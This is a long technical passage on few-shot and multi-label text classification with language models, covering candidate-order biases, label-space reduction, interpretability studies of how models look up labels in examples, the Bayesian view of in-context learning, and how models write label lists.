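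Real texts contain evidence for a label that competes with such a rule, so the effect should be weaker than with random words. In tests on four real benchmarks, the position of the correct answer varied in both the examples and the test question. Using dashes and full answers made accuracy more stable for most models on three of the benchmarks and for 7 of the 13 models on the fourth. These tests mix the influence of the examples with each model's own preference for certain positions, so they can't show how much the examples contributed.

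### Learning to choose the first candidate

A good retriever can produce such one-sided examples by accident. Suppose it ranks a correct label first for 80% of texts, and the prompt writer shows five examples, each with its ranked candidate list. If the examples are independent, a correct label comes first in all five about 33% of the time, and in at least four about 74% of the time. In those cases, the rule "choose the first candidate" fits the examples as well, or nearly as well, as "choose the label that fits the text".

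A model that learned the second rule would be right on 80% of new texts, which would look respectable. But it would be wrong whenever the retriever's first choice was wrong, and those are the texts where a language model is most needed. In the hotel example, it would answer "noise" and miss "billing" and "cleanliness".

Examples with several correct labels can teach a similar rule. If the correct labels are usually the first two candidates, the model might learn to choose the first two regardless of the text. In the hotel review, the model would then wrongly add food and drink and miss two correct labels.

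Having a language model write the examples may not balance the positions of the correct answers. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) examined where models put the correct answer when writing multiple-choice questions. Llama models favored A in two of three tasks, and nearly all models used D too rarely. When the options had no letters, the preference for putting the correct answer first became stronger. Anyone who uses such examples should therefore check the positions of the correct answers.

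A simple precaution is to shuffle the candidates separately in each example, so that the correct labels appear in different positions. The new text's list can stay ranked. Spreading the answers evenly may not remove the bias, and Li and colleagues give contradictory explanations for their five examples, so it is worth testing the shuffle on the model in question.

### Why ranking can still help

Primacy bias improves accuracy when the candidate labels are ranked well. In the formula for $\ell$, a good ranking raises $r_1$, the share of texts whose correct label comes first. A model that favors the first label is then correct more often, even if it is no better at inferring the label from the text.

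Vandemoortele, Steenwinckel and colleagues (2025), in *From Haystack to Needle*, used ranking to improve classification without labelled examples. Their method, Label Space Reduction, has four steps:

1. The language model chooses a label for every text from the full list, in random order.
2. A small classifier learns from these answers and estimates the probability of each label for each text.
3. A program sorts the labels by that probability and removes the unlikely ones.
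4. The language model answers again from the shorter, ranked list, and the cycle repeats.

The final answer is the most frequent one over all rounds. Vandemoortele and colleagues tested this on seven datasets with 11 to 102 categories. The table shows the average gain in macro-F1 for Llama-3.1-70B:

| Method | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| Vote over 15 answers, no ranking | 1.6 |
| All labels kept, but ranked | 5.5 |
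| About 10 labels kept | 6.5 |
| About 5 labels kept | 7.0 |
| About 2 labels kept | 7.0 |
| About 1.5 labels kept | 6.5 |

Ranking alone achieved 78.6% of the best gain, although nothing in the prompt indicated that the order meant anything. With about two labels kept, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a smaller gain of 3.3 points, but it started from higher scores.

These figures don't prove that being first in the list caused the gain. The classifier pools the language model's answers over thousands of texts, so its ranking contains information that a single prompt lacks. Testing the same ranking in reverse order would show how much of the gain depends on position, but Vandemoortele and colleagues don't report such a test.

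On new texts, the language model choosing from the classifier's ranked shortlist did better than the classifier alone on all seven datasets. On the texts the classifier had learned from, the classifier alone did better on five of the seven. On encyclopedia articles, the classifier alone scored 3.4 points below the original answers, and the language model with the shortlist scored 6.5 points above them, so the language model must have rejected many of the classifier's first choices.

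Removing labels is riskier than ranking them, because the model can't choose a label that is no longer on the list. Vandemoortele and colleagues saw this happen with rare categories. On one set of requests to a voice assistant, keeping about 1.5 labels gained 1.8 points, ranking alone gained 2.8, and keeping about ten labels gained 3.5. Errors on difficult categories built up from round to round.

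The danger is greater when a text has several correct labels, which they leave for future work. Their program removes every label whose probability is below a set fraction of the highest one, though it always keeps the language model's latest answer. Suppose the classifier gives the hotel review these probabilities, and the fraction is one fifth:

| Label | Probability | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| noise | 60% | yes |
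| food and drink | 12% | yes |
| billing | 11% | no |
| booking | 8% | no |
| cleanliness | 6% | no |
| staff | 3% | no |

The 12% cutoff removes two of the three correct labels and keeps a wrong one. The classifier learns from answers with one label each, so its probabilities add up to one, and a high probability for the first label lowers the others. For multi-label texts, ranking the labels without removing any, or estimating a separate probability for each, would be safer.

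### Permuting the candidates

Averaging over several orders works for candidates, as it does for examples. Repeatedly moving the first label of the hotel list to the end gives six orders, which together put every label in every position once. Zheng and colleagues used rotations like these and found that other sets of orders with the same property worked about as well.

In the simple additive model, averaging the scores over the $n$ rotations gives

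$$\bar{u}(y) = s(x, y) + w_y + \bar{a} + \bar{t}$$

The averages $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{t}$ are the same for every label, so the preferences for places and letters cancel. The preference for the word, $w_y$, remains because the word moves with its label. Zheng and colleagues average probabilities instead of scores, so the cancellation is only approximate. If the model has learned a rule from the examples about where answers appear in the list, that rule is also a preference for a place, so permuting only the new text's candidates should weaken it too.

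A catalogue of 50 labels needs 50 calls for a full set of rotations, although a few random orders may be enough.

When the model writes lists of labels, the threshold for keeping a label matters too. Suppose a model names only one label for the hotel review, whichever correct one stands nearest the top. The six rotations would then give these answers:

| First candidate in the list | Answer |
|---|---|
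| noise | noise |
| food and drink | billing |
| billing | billing |
| booking | cleanliness |
| cleanliness | cleanliness |
| staff | noise |

Each correct label appears in two of the six answers. Keeping only labels named in more than half the answers would return nothing, while keeping every label named at least twice would return all three correct ones. A lower threshold finds more missed labels but also lets in more wrong ones, so the threshold should be chosen using texts whose correct labels are all known.

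## What happens inside the model

Experiments on the inner workings of language models suggest that few-shot classification is partly a lookup, in which the model finds the examples that resemble the new text and copies their labels into its answer. This lookup can produce both majority-label bias and recency bias. The most detailed evidence comes from small models that had to choose between two labels, so it bears more on why examples favor one label than on why a model omits others.

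### How information moves between tokens

A language model turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to this vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, has 36 layers. The final total at the last token of the prompt determines the score of every possible next token, including the labels.

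Attention heads carry information from one token to another. Qwen3-4B has 32 in every layer. A head uses the residual stream to compute a query for the current token, and a key and a value for that token and every earlier one. The keys determine where the head copies information from, because a token gets more attention weight the better its key matches the query. The weights add up to one. The values determine what the head copies, since it averages them by weight and adds the result to the current token's residual stream.

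A head can attend to a label without affecting the answer. To test for an effect with activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copy some of the internal numbers (activations) from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes. In a knockout, they replace a head's output with its average over many prompts, or with zero, to see what the model does without that head.

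Many of these experiments measure the margin, the logarithm of the odds between two labels, in units called nats:

$$m = \ln \frac{P(\text{correct label})}{P(\text{other label})}, \qquad \text{odds} = e^{m}$$

A margin of 0 means even odds, 1 nat means 2.7 to 1, and 2 nats mean 7.4 to 1. Each additional nat multiplies the odds by 2.7.

### Early accounts of the lookup

In 2022, Olsson and colleagues described induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it. If "Hotel Bristol" appears in a prompt and "Hotel" appears again later, an induction head raises the score of "Bristol". Classification requires a looser match, because a new text rarely repeats an example word for word.

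"Label Words Are Anchors" suggests that the information for such a match may sit at the label words in the examples. Wang and colleagues stopped these words from attending to the text before them. This changed the predictions of GPT2-XL and GPT-J considerably when done in the first five layers, but had little effect in the last five. Isolating random other words in the first five layers also had little effect. The label words must therefore collect information about their examples in the early layers.

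In *How do Large Language Models Learn In-Context?*, Yu and Ananiadou (2024) looked for the attention heads that use this information. They tested Llama-7B and GPT-J on sentences with the meaningless labels "foo" and "bar", and in each model found six heads that promoted "foo" and six that promoted "bar". Average accuracy fell from 87.6% to 24.4% when they switched off the six heads for the correct label, and rose to about 99% when they switched off the six for the wrong label. They proposed that the queries and keys in these heads measure how similar the new text is to each example, while the values carry the labels.

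Their hypothesis could explain both biases. A label with more examples gets more attention in total, and when they removed one "foo" example, attention shifted from "foo" to "bar". They attributed recency bias to the information about word order that models add to their vectors, which raised the attention to later labels. Removing its influence from these heads reduced the variation in accuracy across example orders by 23.4% in Llama-7B and 10.6% in GPT-J. Most of the variation remained, so these heads can't be the only source of the order effects.

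### A class and a label at each label token

Gao and Gao traced how Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B look up the answer in the examples. Suppose a prompt contains six pleasant hotel reviews labeled "foo" and six unpleasant ones labeled "bar", then ends with "The shower never got warm" and an arrow. The right answer is "bar", which the model can learn only from the examples.

About 20 attention heads in the middle layers first copy each review's class to the label token after it. The residual stream at a "bar" token then contains both the label and the fact that it followed an unpleasant review. Gao and Gao call this a slot. Later heads use the class as the key and the label as the value.

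Two changes to the prompt separate the key from the value. Swapping "foo" and "bar" throughout changes the labels but not the classes. Replacing one example's sentence with a sentence of the other class does the reverse. Gao and Gao then patched only the keys or only the values of eight heads that read the slots most sharply. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B in nats:

| Change to the prompt | Effect of the whole change | Patching eight heads' keys | Patching eight heads' values |
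|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the two labels everywhere | −7.18 | +0.56 | −2.16 |
| Change the class of one sentence | −2.87 | −0.55 | +0.10 |

As expected, swapping the labels acted through the attention values, and changing the sentence acted through the keys. The eight heads account for only part of each effect, but patching the values at the label tokens across all heads in layers 21 to 29 reproduced 86% of the label swap's effect. Substituting a new sentence of the same class moved the margin by 0.08 nats, so the sentence's class mattered much more than its wording.

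The second row also shows that a single mislabeled example in a six-example prompt divided Qwen's odds of giving the right answer by about 18. Qwen may be unusually sensitive, though, because similar changes caused drops of only 0.33 nats in SmolLM3 and 0.23 nats in Llama.

A slot is useful only if the model can compute the class. These models never learned from examples to sort words by their third letter or by whether they had an odd or even number of letters. Gao and Gao found no simple internal signal for such classes. When they wrote a class signal into the model by hand, accuracy on such prompts rose from 50% to 71%. By analogy, extra examples may not help a model tell two catalogue labels apart if it has no internal signal that separates them.

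### Matching the new text to the slots

At the final arrow, the model has to compute the class of the new review. In Qwen, replacing the output of two heads with their output for a review of the other class reproduced 40% of the effect of changing the review itself. About 90 heads in the upper layers, which Gao and Gao call readers, then compare this class with the keys in the slots. In the hotel prompt, they attend mostly to the six labels after unpleasant reviews and copy "bar".

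The share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels follows from the softmax:

$$a = \frac{n e^{L}}{n e^{L} + (N-n) + R + e^{S}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of example labels, and $n$ is the number that match the new text. Compared with a label that doesn't match, a matching label gets $e^{L}$ times as much attention, the prompt's first token gets $e^{S}$ times as much, and all other tokens together get $R$ times as much. For example, if six of twelve labels match and $e^{L} = 10$, $e^{S} = 20$ and $R = 4$, then the matching labels together receive 60/90, or 67%, of the attention.

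This formula shows how majority-label bias could arise. Suppose nine examples have the label "foo" and three have "bar", and the new text is unpleasant. If the text is clear and $e^{L}$ is 10, the ratio of attention on "bar" to "foo" is 30 to 9, so "bar" wins. If the text is vague and $e^{L}$ is only 2, the ratio is 6 to 9, so "foo" wins. The more common label would win only when the evidence for the other label is weak.

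Gao and Gao fitted the constants for each head on prompts with twelve examples, and the formula matched the measured attention to within 0.1 for 127 of 140 heads in Qwen. But on prompts with 18 examples, it overestimated attention to the matching labels for more than 90% of the heads. In longer prompts, each head seems to divide a nearly fixed amount of attention among more labels. The calculation with nine "foo" examples is therefore a guide only to prompts of about that length, not to prompts with hundreds of examples.

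Knocking out 20 reader heads lowered the margin by 0.74 nats, which roughly halves the odds of the right answer. Knocking out 20 random heads from the same layers had almost no effect. In a patching test, the outputs of 20 reader heads accounted for 60% of the difference between two prompts with opposite classes, compared with about half in Llama and all of it in SmolLM3.

No single reader was essential. The largest loss from knocking out one reader in Qwen was 0.09 nats. No head contributed more than 0.2 nats directly to the answer, so a margin of 1.3 nats requires at least seven heads. Disabling one head is therefore unlikely to remove majority-label bias from such a model.

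### Repeated labels open the readout

Most text contains no labeled examples, so a model that always copied a label after an arrow would usually be wrong. But a head's attention weights have to add up to one, so it can't attend to nothing. The reader heads put their unused attention on the first token of the prompt, which serves as a sink.

In Qwen, a signal that some label has appeared twice draws attention away from the sink. Gao and Gao added this signal by hand to prompts where every label was different. In three strong readers, the sink's score relative to a matching label fell by 1.75 to 3.65 nats, so its relative attention weight fell by a factor of 6 to 38. The repetition signal therefore increases attention on matching labels, whereas raising $e^{S}$ from 20 to 200 in the worked example would cut it from 67% to 22%.

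The signal helps explain why a few extra examples can matter so much. The model retrieved the right label about 20% of the time with one example per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. A label that appeared only once still worked if other labels in the prompt repeated.

How repetition affects the answer is less clear than how the lookup works. Knocking out 16 heads that detect repeated tokens removed only about half of the signal difference between repeated and unrepeated labels. In Qwen, the queries of the 20 readers that Gao and Gao tested carried between a quarter and a half of the signal's effect on the answer, depending on the run. Llama controls the readout much more loosely than Qwen. When no label repeated, Llama still answered with a label from the prompt 67% of the time, compared with 10% for Qwen.

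Gao and Gao also trained small models from scratch to see when such a signal develops. It didn't appear when copying a label was always correct, but when copying was useless in prompts without repeated labels, it appeared in all four models that learned the task.

A prompt for a large catalogue might show each label in just one example, which would leave the readout partly closed in a model like Qwen. But if the prompt also contains a candidate list, every label in an example appears at least twice. Gao and Gao didn't test prompts with candidate lists, so we don't know whether repeating a label this way would open the readout further.

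### Heads that suppress the latest label

The attention heads that read the example labels give more weight to later ones. Their attention scores rise by 0.5 to 0.85 nats from the first example to the last, so the last label gets 1.6 to 2.3 times the attention weight of the first if both match equally well. The odds of the model's answer needn't change by the same factor.

In Qwen, 24 other heads, which Gao and Gao call brakes, push against the most recent label. With the brakes in place, changing the order of twelve examples in the prompt had no effect on the average margin. Without the brakes, the model preferred whichever label came last. The readers therefore had a recency bias that the brakes cancelled.

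The cancellation works only on average. On half of the prompts, reordering the examples still moved the margin by more than one nat, which changes the odds by a factor of at least 2.7. This fits the experiments on example order, where average accuracy could be stable even though many individual answers changed.

The heads that suppress the latest label make the model less dependent on the order of the examples, but also less confident in the right answer. Knocking them out raised the average margin by 1.39 nats, which multiplies the odds of the correct label by four. Knocking out 24 random heads raised it by 0.22 nats.

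The balance between readers and brakes may differ from model to model, which could explain why some models show a strong recency bias and others hardly any. It is unclear how training sets this balance. Gao and Gao expected fine-tuning Qwen on prompts with many examples to strengthen the brakes, but removing the brakes afterwards had about the same effect as it did after fine-tuning on prompts with few examples.

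### Labels with a meaning of their own

Real labels such as "noise" and "billing" mean something to the model before it has seen any examples. To separate this from the lookup, Gao and Gao wrote each prompt once with normal word labels and once with the two labels swapped. In the first version, the examples and the meanings of the words favor the same answer. In the second, they favor opposite answers. If $m_1$ is the margin with normal labels and $m_2$ the margin with swapped labels, both measured in favor of the answer that follows the examples, then

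$$\text{pull of the examples} = \frac{m_1 + m_2}{2}, \qquad \text{pull of the meaning} = \frac{m_1 - m_2}{2}$$

The table gives the results in nats for four sizes of the same model:

| Qwen3 base model | Normal labels | Swapped labels | Pull of the examples | Pull of the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 2.18 | −0.03 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| 1.7 billion | 3.30 | 0.14 | 1.72 | 1.58 |
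| 4 billion | 5.40 | 0.35 | 2.87 | 2.52 |
| 8 billion | 6.74 | 1.05 | 3.90 | 2.85 |

In the smallest model, the examples and the labels' usual meanings had almost equal influence, so swapping the labels left neither answer clearly favored. In the largest, the examples had more influence, with odds of 2.9 to 1 in their favor. A near tie like the smallest model's could also explain why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave the normal answer about half the time after eight film reviews with inverted labels.

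Instruction tuning made both pulls in the 4-billion-parameter model roughly 2.5 times as strong, at 7.30 nats for the examples and 6.75 for the meaning, so their relative strength changed little. The lookup heads from the base model still accounted for most of the examples' pull.

### Answers that change in later layers

The logit lens shows how a model's answer develops from layer to layer. It applies the model's final scoring step to the residual stream of an earlier layer, as if the model stopped there. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) used it in *Overthinking the Truth* on prompts whose examples had consistently wrong labels.

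In GPT-J, correct and incorrect examples led to similar accuracy up to about layer 13. After that, accuracy rose with correct examples and fell with incorrect ones. Averaged over 14 datasets, GPT-J scored 37.4% with incorrect examples, and 47.7% when the researchers switched off everything after layer 16. With correct examples, switching off those layers lowered accuracy only slightly, from 65.5% to 64.0%. GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX gained much less from having their later layers switched off.

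Halawi and colleagues attributed part of the fall in accuracy to attention heads in late layers that attend to the labels of similar examples and copy them even when they are wrong. Switching off five such heads in GPT-J closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correct examples and prompts with incorrect ones, on average. The researchers had chosen the heads using a single artificial task, but switching them off also worked on other datasets, which suggests that the heads copy labels generally.

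The early layers no longer did better than chance on film reviews when the labels were "A" and "B" instead of "Positive" and "Negative". The answer in those layers had probably been based on the ordinary meanings of the label words.

Liu found a more extreme case when all eight examples were labeled "cat". In Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, the logit lens gave the right answer for nearly 100% of dog descriptions in layers 9 to 11. By layer 14, that share had fallen to zero. Liu concludes that the model computes the correct answer and later layers override it.

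Liu's measure counts only dogs, so a middle layer that leaned toward "dog" for every text would also score 100%. With balanced labels, accuracy still fell from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end, so much of the late decline occurs even without identical labels. Halawi and colleagues provide better evidence that a correct answer can be present and then lost, because their measure covers all the labels and corrects for a general preference for one of them.

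### Restoring the answer in three layers

To find where the override happens, Liu patched activations in Pythia-1B. For each description of a dog, Liu took the output of the attention heads at the last token from a prompt with balanced labels. These activations then replaced the ones in layers 7, 10 and 11 of the run with eight "cat" labels. The measure of success was

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{identical}}}{P_{\text{balanced}} - P_{\text{identical}}}$$

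where each $P$ is the probability of "dog". On average, the patch raised this probability from 4.8% to 43.1%, compared with 44.3% for the balanced prompt. Calculated separately for each description and then averaged, the recovery was 98.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 84% to 112%. The choice of layers mattered: across all 560 possible sets of three layers, mean recovery was 18%.

A recovery near 100% only restores the balanced prompt's performance. With that prompt, Pythia-1B recognized just 56% of the dogs.

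Changing the patched layers alone is enough to bring back the balanced prompt's answer. To test whether the bias also depends on specific heads, Liu switched off those that most strongly promoted "cat" over "dog". The probability of "dog" stayed near zero, apparently because other heads carry the same label to the answer. Switching off the heads that promote "cat" also made the model worse with balanced labels, so they are part of its normal way of answering and not a special source of error.

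The slots that Gao and Gao describe would explain both results. If all eight examples have the label "cat", every slot has the value "cat", so the readers copy "cat" whichever example they match to the new text. Removing a few readers changes nothing because the others copy the same word, whereas activations from a balanced prompt add "dog", which none of the slots contain. But Gao and Gao didn't test prompts with identical labels, and they studied different models.

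### The Bayesian account

A lookup describes the steps of the computation. The Bayesian account describes what the computation achieves: the model infers which task the examples come from and answers accordingly. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave the original version. In simplified form,

$$P(y \mid C, x) = \sum_{\tau} P(y \mid x, \tau)\, P(\tau \mid C, x)$$

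where $\tau$ is a possible task, such as "name the person's nationality". The model weighs each task's answer by how probable that task is given the examples $C$ and the new text $x$. As examples accumulate, one task should come to dominate.

Xie and colleagues proved that, as the number of examples grows, the model's predictions approach the best possible ones if the right task is distinct enough from the alternatives. Their proof assumes that the training text came from hidden Markov models, which are far simpler than human language, and that the language model has learned the probabilities of that text exactly. The proof shows how in-context learning could arise from predicting text, but not that real models work this way.

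Liu argues that the collapse under identical labels contradicts this account, partly because Qwen3-8B's accuracy dropped suddenly when the last of eight labels became "cat", whereas a Bayesian learner should update smoothly.

A Bayesian learner can change its answer just as suddenly. Suppose it considers two tasks. In one, the answer is "cat" 99% of the time whatever the text. In the other, the answer depends on the animal and half the labels are "cat". It starts out thinking the second task 100 times as likely. To keep the calculation simple, it looks only at the labels of the examples. After seven "cat" labels and one "dog", the probability of the constant task is

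$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.99^7 \times 0.01}{0.01 \times 0.99^7 \times 0.01 + 0.5^8} \approx 2\%$$

if the prior odds are 1 to 100. After eight "cat" labels, it is about 70%. One label is enough to switch the answer from "dog" to "cat", because a single "dog" is strong evidence against a constant answer. Liu in fact acknowledges that identical labels are strong evidence for a constant-answer task under the Bayesian account.

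Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, show that evidence that builds up gradually can produce a sudden change. A Bayesian learner adds up evidence in log odds, and the probability barely moves when the odds are far from even but changes quickly when they are close to even. Moving the log odds from −2 to +2 nats raises the probability from 12% to 88%. They fitted a formula of this kind to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly on yes-or-no questions with up to 128 examples of answers in a particular persona. Its predictions correlated with the model's probabilities at r = 0.98 on held-out data.

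The formula doesn't prove that Llama is a Bayesian learner, because its constants were estimated from Llama's own behavior. It also gives each additional example less weight, whereas an ideal learner's evidence from independent examples would, on average, grow in proportion to their number.

Liu also argues from the examples with varied nonsense labels. Since no sensible task produces such labels, Liu expects a Bayesian learner to learn nothing from them and return to ordinary words like "dog". The models instead favored the nonsense words. But a prompt can also provide evidence about the form of the answer. In the version of the account in *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the model infers the format as well as the task. A learner that sees eight answers from a small set of odd words has good reason to expect the ninth to come from that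 set too, even if it can't tell which word it will be.

Liu also argues that no Bayesian learner would compute the right answer in its middle layers and then discard it. But the Bayesian formula relates the prompt to the final probabilities and doesn't specify the order of the steps in between. A model could first compute the answer that the text suggests and later combine it with evidence that all the labels are the same.

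Order effects are a more serious problem for the Bayesian account. A Bayesian learner that assumes the order of the examples carries no information must make the same prediction for any order, but in the experiments with reordered examples, the model's predictions often change. *AutoElicit* (2024), one of several works to discuss a related test, cites evidence that language models violate the martingale property, which such a learner must satisfy. Under this property, the learner's current prediction equals the average of the predictions it expects to make after seeing more data.

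Sensitivity to the order of examples counts against the idea that a model weighs all examples equally and updates exactly. It doesn't rule out every Bayesian account, since a learner may treat order as informative. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text to illustrate their Bayesian theory, and those models were also sensitive to order.

### From one label to several

Gao and Gao restrict their account to short sentences, single-token labels and at most twelve examples. Most of their tests used two labels. Their largest model, like Liu's, had 8 billion parameters. Strong commercial models may use a similar lookup, but these experiments can't show whether they do.

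The answers in these experiments also had only one label each. In a multi-label example such as "noise, billing", two label tokens follow the same text. If both stored the text's class, the parts of the circuit that read them could copy either one. The model would then have to write one label after another, and the circuit does not explain what makes it continue or stop.

The brakes push against the latest label in the examples. If they also respond to a label the model has just written, they could help it move on to a different one, but they might have no effect on whether it stops. To test this, one could let a model write "noise" for the hotel review with three correct labels, then patch the readers or knock out the brakes and measure the probabilities of "billing" and of ending the list.

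## Generating several labels one at a time

A language model that gives a text several labels usually writes them as a list. After each label, it either adds another or ends the list. It can therefore miss a correct label because it gives that label a low score or because it ends the list too soon. The examples in a prompt can affect both the scores and when the list ends.

### Labels that compete for probability

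Language models learn to predict the one token that comes next, so their labels have to compete. For labels with raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_L$, softmax gives label $i$ the probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{L} e^{z_j}}$$

A classifier built for multi-label tasks usually applies a function called the sigmoid to each score separately:

$$\sigma(z_i) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_i}}$$

Suppose the scores for the three correct labels of the hotel review are 4, 3 and 1:

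| Label | Score | Softmax | Sigmoid | Sigmoid after subtracting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| noise | 4 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| billing | 3 | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| cleanliness | 1 | 0.04 | 0.73 | 0.12 |

If a program keeps every label that scores above 0.5, it keeps only "noise" with softmax but all three labels with the sigmoids. Softmax scores sum to 1, so two labels can never both score above 0.5, however well they fit.

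The last column shows why we can't simply swap one formula for the other. Subtracting 3 from every score changes the sigmoids, with cleanliness dropping from 0.73 to 0.12, but leaves the softmax probabilities the same. The sigmoids are only useful if a score of zero means that a label is as likely to apply as not, and training with softmax doesn't ensure this because shifting every score equally has no effect on its probabilities.

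Ma and colleagues tried using the score of the word "none" as the zero point. With the instruction-tuned Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, this gave an F1 of 0.27 on the emotion dataset GoEmotions, compared with 0.39 for the labels the model wrote. The resulting probability for each label differed by an average of 0.67 from the share of human annotators who chose it. Few of the seven emotions apply to any one comment, so most of these probabilities must have been far too high. This is probably because "none" becomes very improbable as soon as one label fits, which lifts the other labels above zero too.

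A separate yes-or-no question about each label has a natural zero point, where "yes" and "no" are equally probable. But asking all the questions in one prompt can fail. In *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers*, diffusion models given an empty answer slot for every label filled the first slot with "yes" for 99.4% of GoEmotions comments and 100% of a set of news articles. These models don't have to write from left to right, so writing in that order can't be the only obstacle to judging several labels together.

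*Koa-decision* (2026) proposes training a model to spread one softmax over all the correct labels. The hotel review's three labels, for example, might each have a target of 1/3. The model then doesn't have to write a list, but a probability of 0.2 could still belong either to one of five correct labels or to a weak runner-up in a text with only one correct label.

### Llama 3, step by step

Ma and colleagues studied how models write lists of labels by recording the label probabilities at the start of each label. They used prompts with ten demonstrations and Llama 3 models with 8 and 70 billion weights, in base, instruction-tuned and task-trained versions. Three of the four datasets contain human judgments: SemEval (11 emotions in tweets), GoEmotions, and MFRC (six moral values in Reddit comments). In the fourth, Boxes, the task is to name the objects in a box after a series of moves, so the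 answers are matters of fact.

At each step, the probability tended to concentrate on one label. On SemEval, the top label typically had about 40% of the probability in the smaller base model and often close to 100% in the large instruction-tuned one. After the model wrote that label, the probability concentrated on a different one.

If the first step ranked all the labels by how well they fit, the runner-up should usually come next. On SemEval, it didn't come next in 48.1% to 69.2% of cases:

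| Llama 3 model | Runner-up came next | If not next, runner-up never came |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, base | 40.1% | 88.1% |
| 8B, instruction-tuned | 42.6% | 85.3% |
| 8B, trained on the task | 30.8% | 90.4% |
| 70B, base | 44.5% | 78.4% |
| 70B, instruction-tuned | 51.9% | 78.8% |
| 70B, trained on the task | 42.6% | 82.8% |

The first column covers the first step, and the second covers all steps after which the model wrote at least one more label.

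The first-step ranking is still informative. A random choice among the ten remaining emotions would pick the runner-up 10% of the time, so these models picked it three to five times as often as chance. The second column looks worse than it is, because in a list of only two labels, a runner-up that didn't come second can't appear later. The table also doesn't show how many of these runner-ups were correct, and leaving out an incorrect one isn't a mistake.

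The second label in a list was also less accurate than the first. Some of this drop would occur even with random guessing. If two of 11 emotions are correct, a random first guess is right 18% of the time, but after a correct first guess, a random second guess is right only 10% of the time.

The Qwen 2.5 models behaved similarly, with the runner-up coming next in 45.0% to 60.4% of cases on SemEval. Ma and colleagues also tested Medusa, a model with extra output components for predicting several tokens at once, and found a rate of 58.0%.

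### The part played by the alphabet

The prompts in these experiments gave the labels in alphabetical order, both in the instructions and in the demonstrations. In a further test on the two 8B models, base and instruction-tuned, Ma and colleagues changed that order and checked which order the answers followed:

| Order in the prompt | Answers in alphabetical order | Answers in the prompt's order |
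|---|---|---|
| Alphabetical | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Random | 35.2% | 40.1% |
| Reverse alphabetical | 15.9% | 71.9% |

A randomly ordered list of two labels is alphabetical half the time, and a list of three one time in six. If the table counts whole lists, the figures for random order are therefore about what a model with no preferred order would produce. When the order in the prompt had a pattern, the models mostly followed it.

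This matters for the runner-up results. Suppose a model always writes labels alphabetically, and each label $j$ applies with probability $p_j$, independently of the others. The probability that label $\ell$ comes first is then

$$P(\text{first} = \ell) = p_\ell \prod_{j \text{ before } \ell} (1 - p_j)$$

For example, a model might give a tweet a probability of 0.40 for anger, 0.95 for disgust, 0.90 for sadness and 0 for every other emotion. If it lists labels alphabetically, the probabilities for the first label are 40% for anger, 57% for disgust and only 2.7% for sadness. The model writes "disgust" and then "sadness", despite sadness's low probability at the first step. It never writes "anger", the second most likely label at that step, because anger comes before disgust in the alphabet.

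This imaginary model had an estimate for every label from the start, yet it produces the same pattern as Llama 3. A low probability at the first step therefore can't show that a model hasn't considered a label. Ma and colleagues suggest that models write the most likely label first and then consider the next one, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that 96.4% of answers list the labels alphabetically. Measuring the runners-up again with the labels in random order would show how much of the effect comes from alphabetical order.

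### Ending the list

Ma and colleagues also compared the label probabilities at the step where a model wrote its last label with those at steps where more labels followed. The probabilities were nearly the same in most cases, so they were little help in predicting whether the list was about to end. The main exception was MFRC, where the base models gave the second most likely label a higher probability when more labels were to follow. On SemEval, some of the larger models instead gave it a higher probability when they were about to stop.

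These measurements compare labels only with one another. The model ends a list with a different token, such as a closing bracket, which competes with the comma that would introduce another label. For a two-label answer, the probabilities multiply roughly like this:

$$P(\text{noise}) \times P(\text{comma} \mid \text{noise}) \times P(\text{billing} \mid \text{noise, comma}) \times P(\text{end} \mid \text{noise, billing})$$

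A model can therefore rank the labels perfectly and still miss some. If it stops after each label with probability $s$, it writes at least $k$ labels with probability $(1-s)^{k-1}$. With $s = 0.4$, it would write a second label 60% of the time and a third 36% of the time, so it would miss at least one of the hotel review's labels in 64% of attempts.

There is direct evidence that a model can compute when to stop separately from what to write next. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images as well as text. Each image was a row of panels, each showing a letter inside a shape, and the model had to list the letters inside one kind of shape, such as stars. After each letter, it wrote either a comma or the token that ends its answer. The researchers found a set of attention heads that control this choice. Patching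 the outputs of these heads made finished lists continue in 100% of cases and unfinished lists stop in 96.8%, while patching random heads had almost no effect.

The same experiments show how the model tracks its progress. In the middle layers, the comma after a letter encodes the number of letters written so far. A few layers later, it encodes a position in the image, such as "done up to panel 4", and the model usually continues with the next matching panel to the right. When the researchers started the answer with only the third matching letter, the model continued with the fourth in 64.4% of cases and went back to the second in 34.4%.

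If a text model works down a candidate list in this way, writing a low-ranked label early could make it skip the labels above it. Qwen3-VL, however, tended to return for skipped letters once nothing was left on the right, so it didn't always lose them. Its task also had clear right answers, whereas deciding whether a tweet expresses a third emotion takes more judgment, and the signal to stop may be weaker there.

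### Probing for later labels

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's internal activations to find out what information they contain. Ma and colleagues trained probes on the last layer at the point where the model writes its first label, and used them to predict which labels the model would write. The table gives micro-F1 for all the labels in an answer and for those after the first:

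| Llama 3 model | GoEmotions, all / later | MFRC, all / later | SemEval, all / later |
|---|---|---|---|
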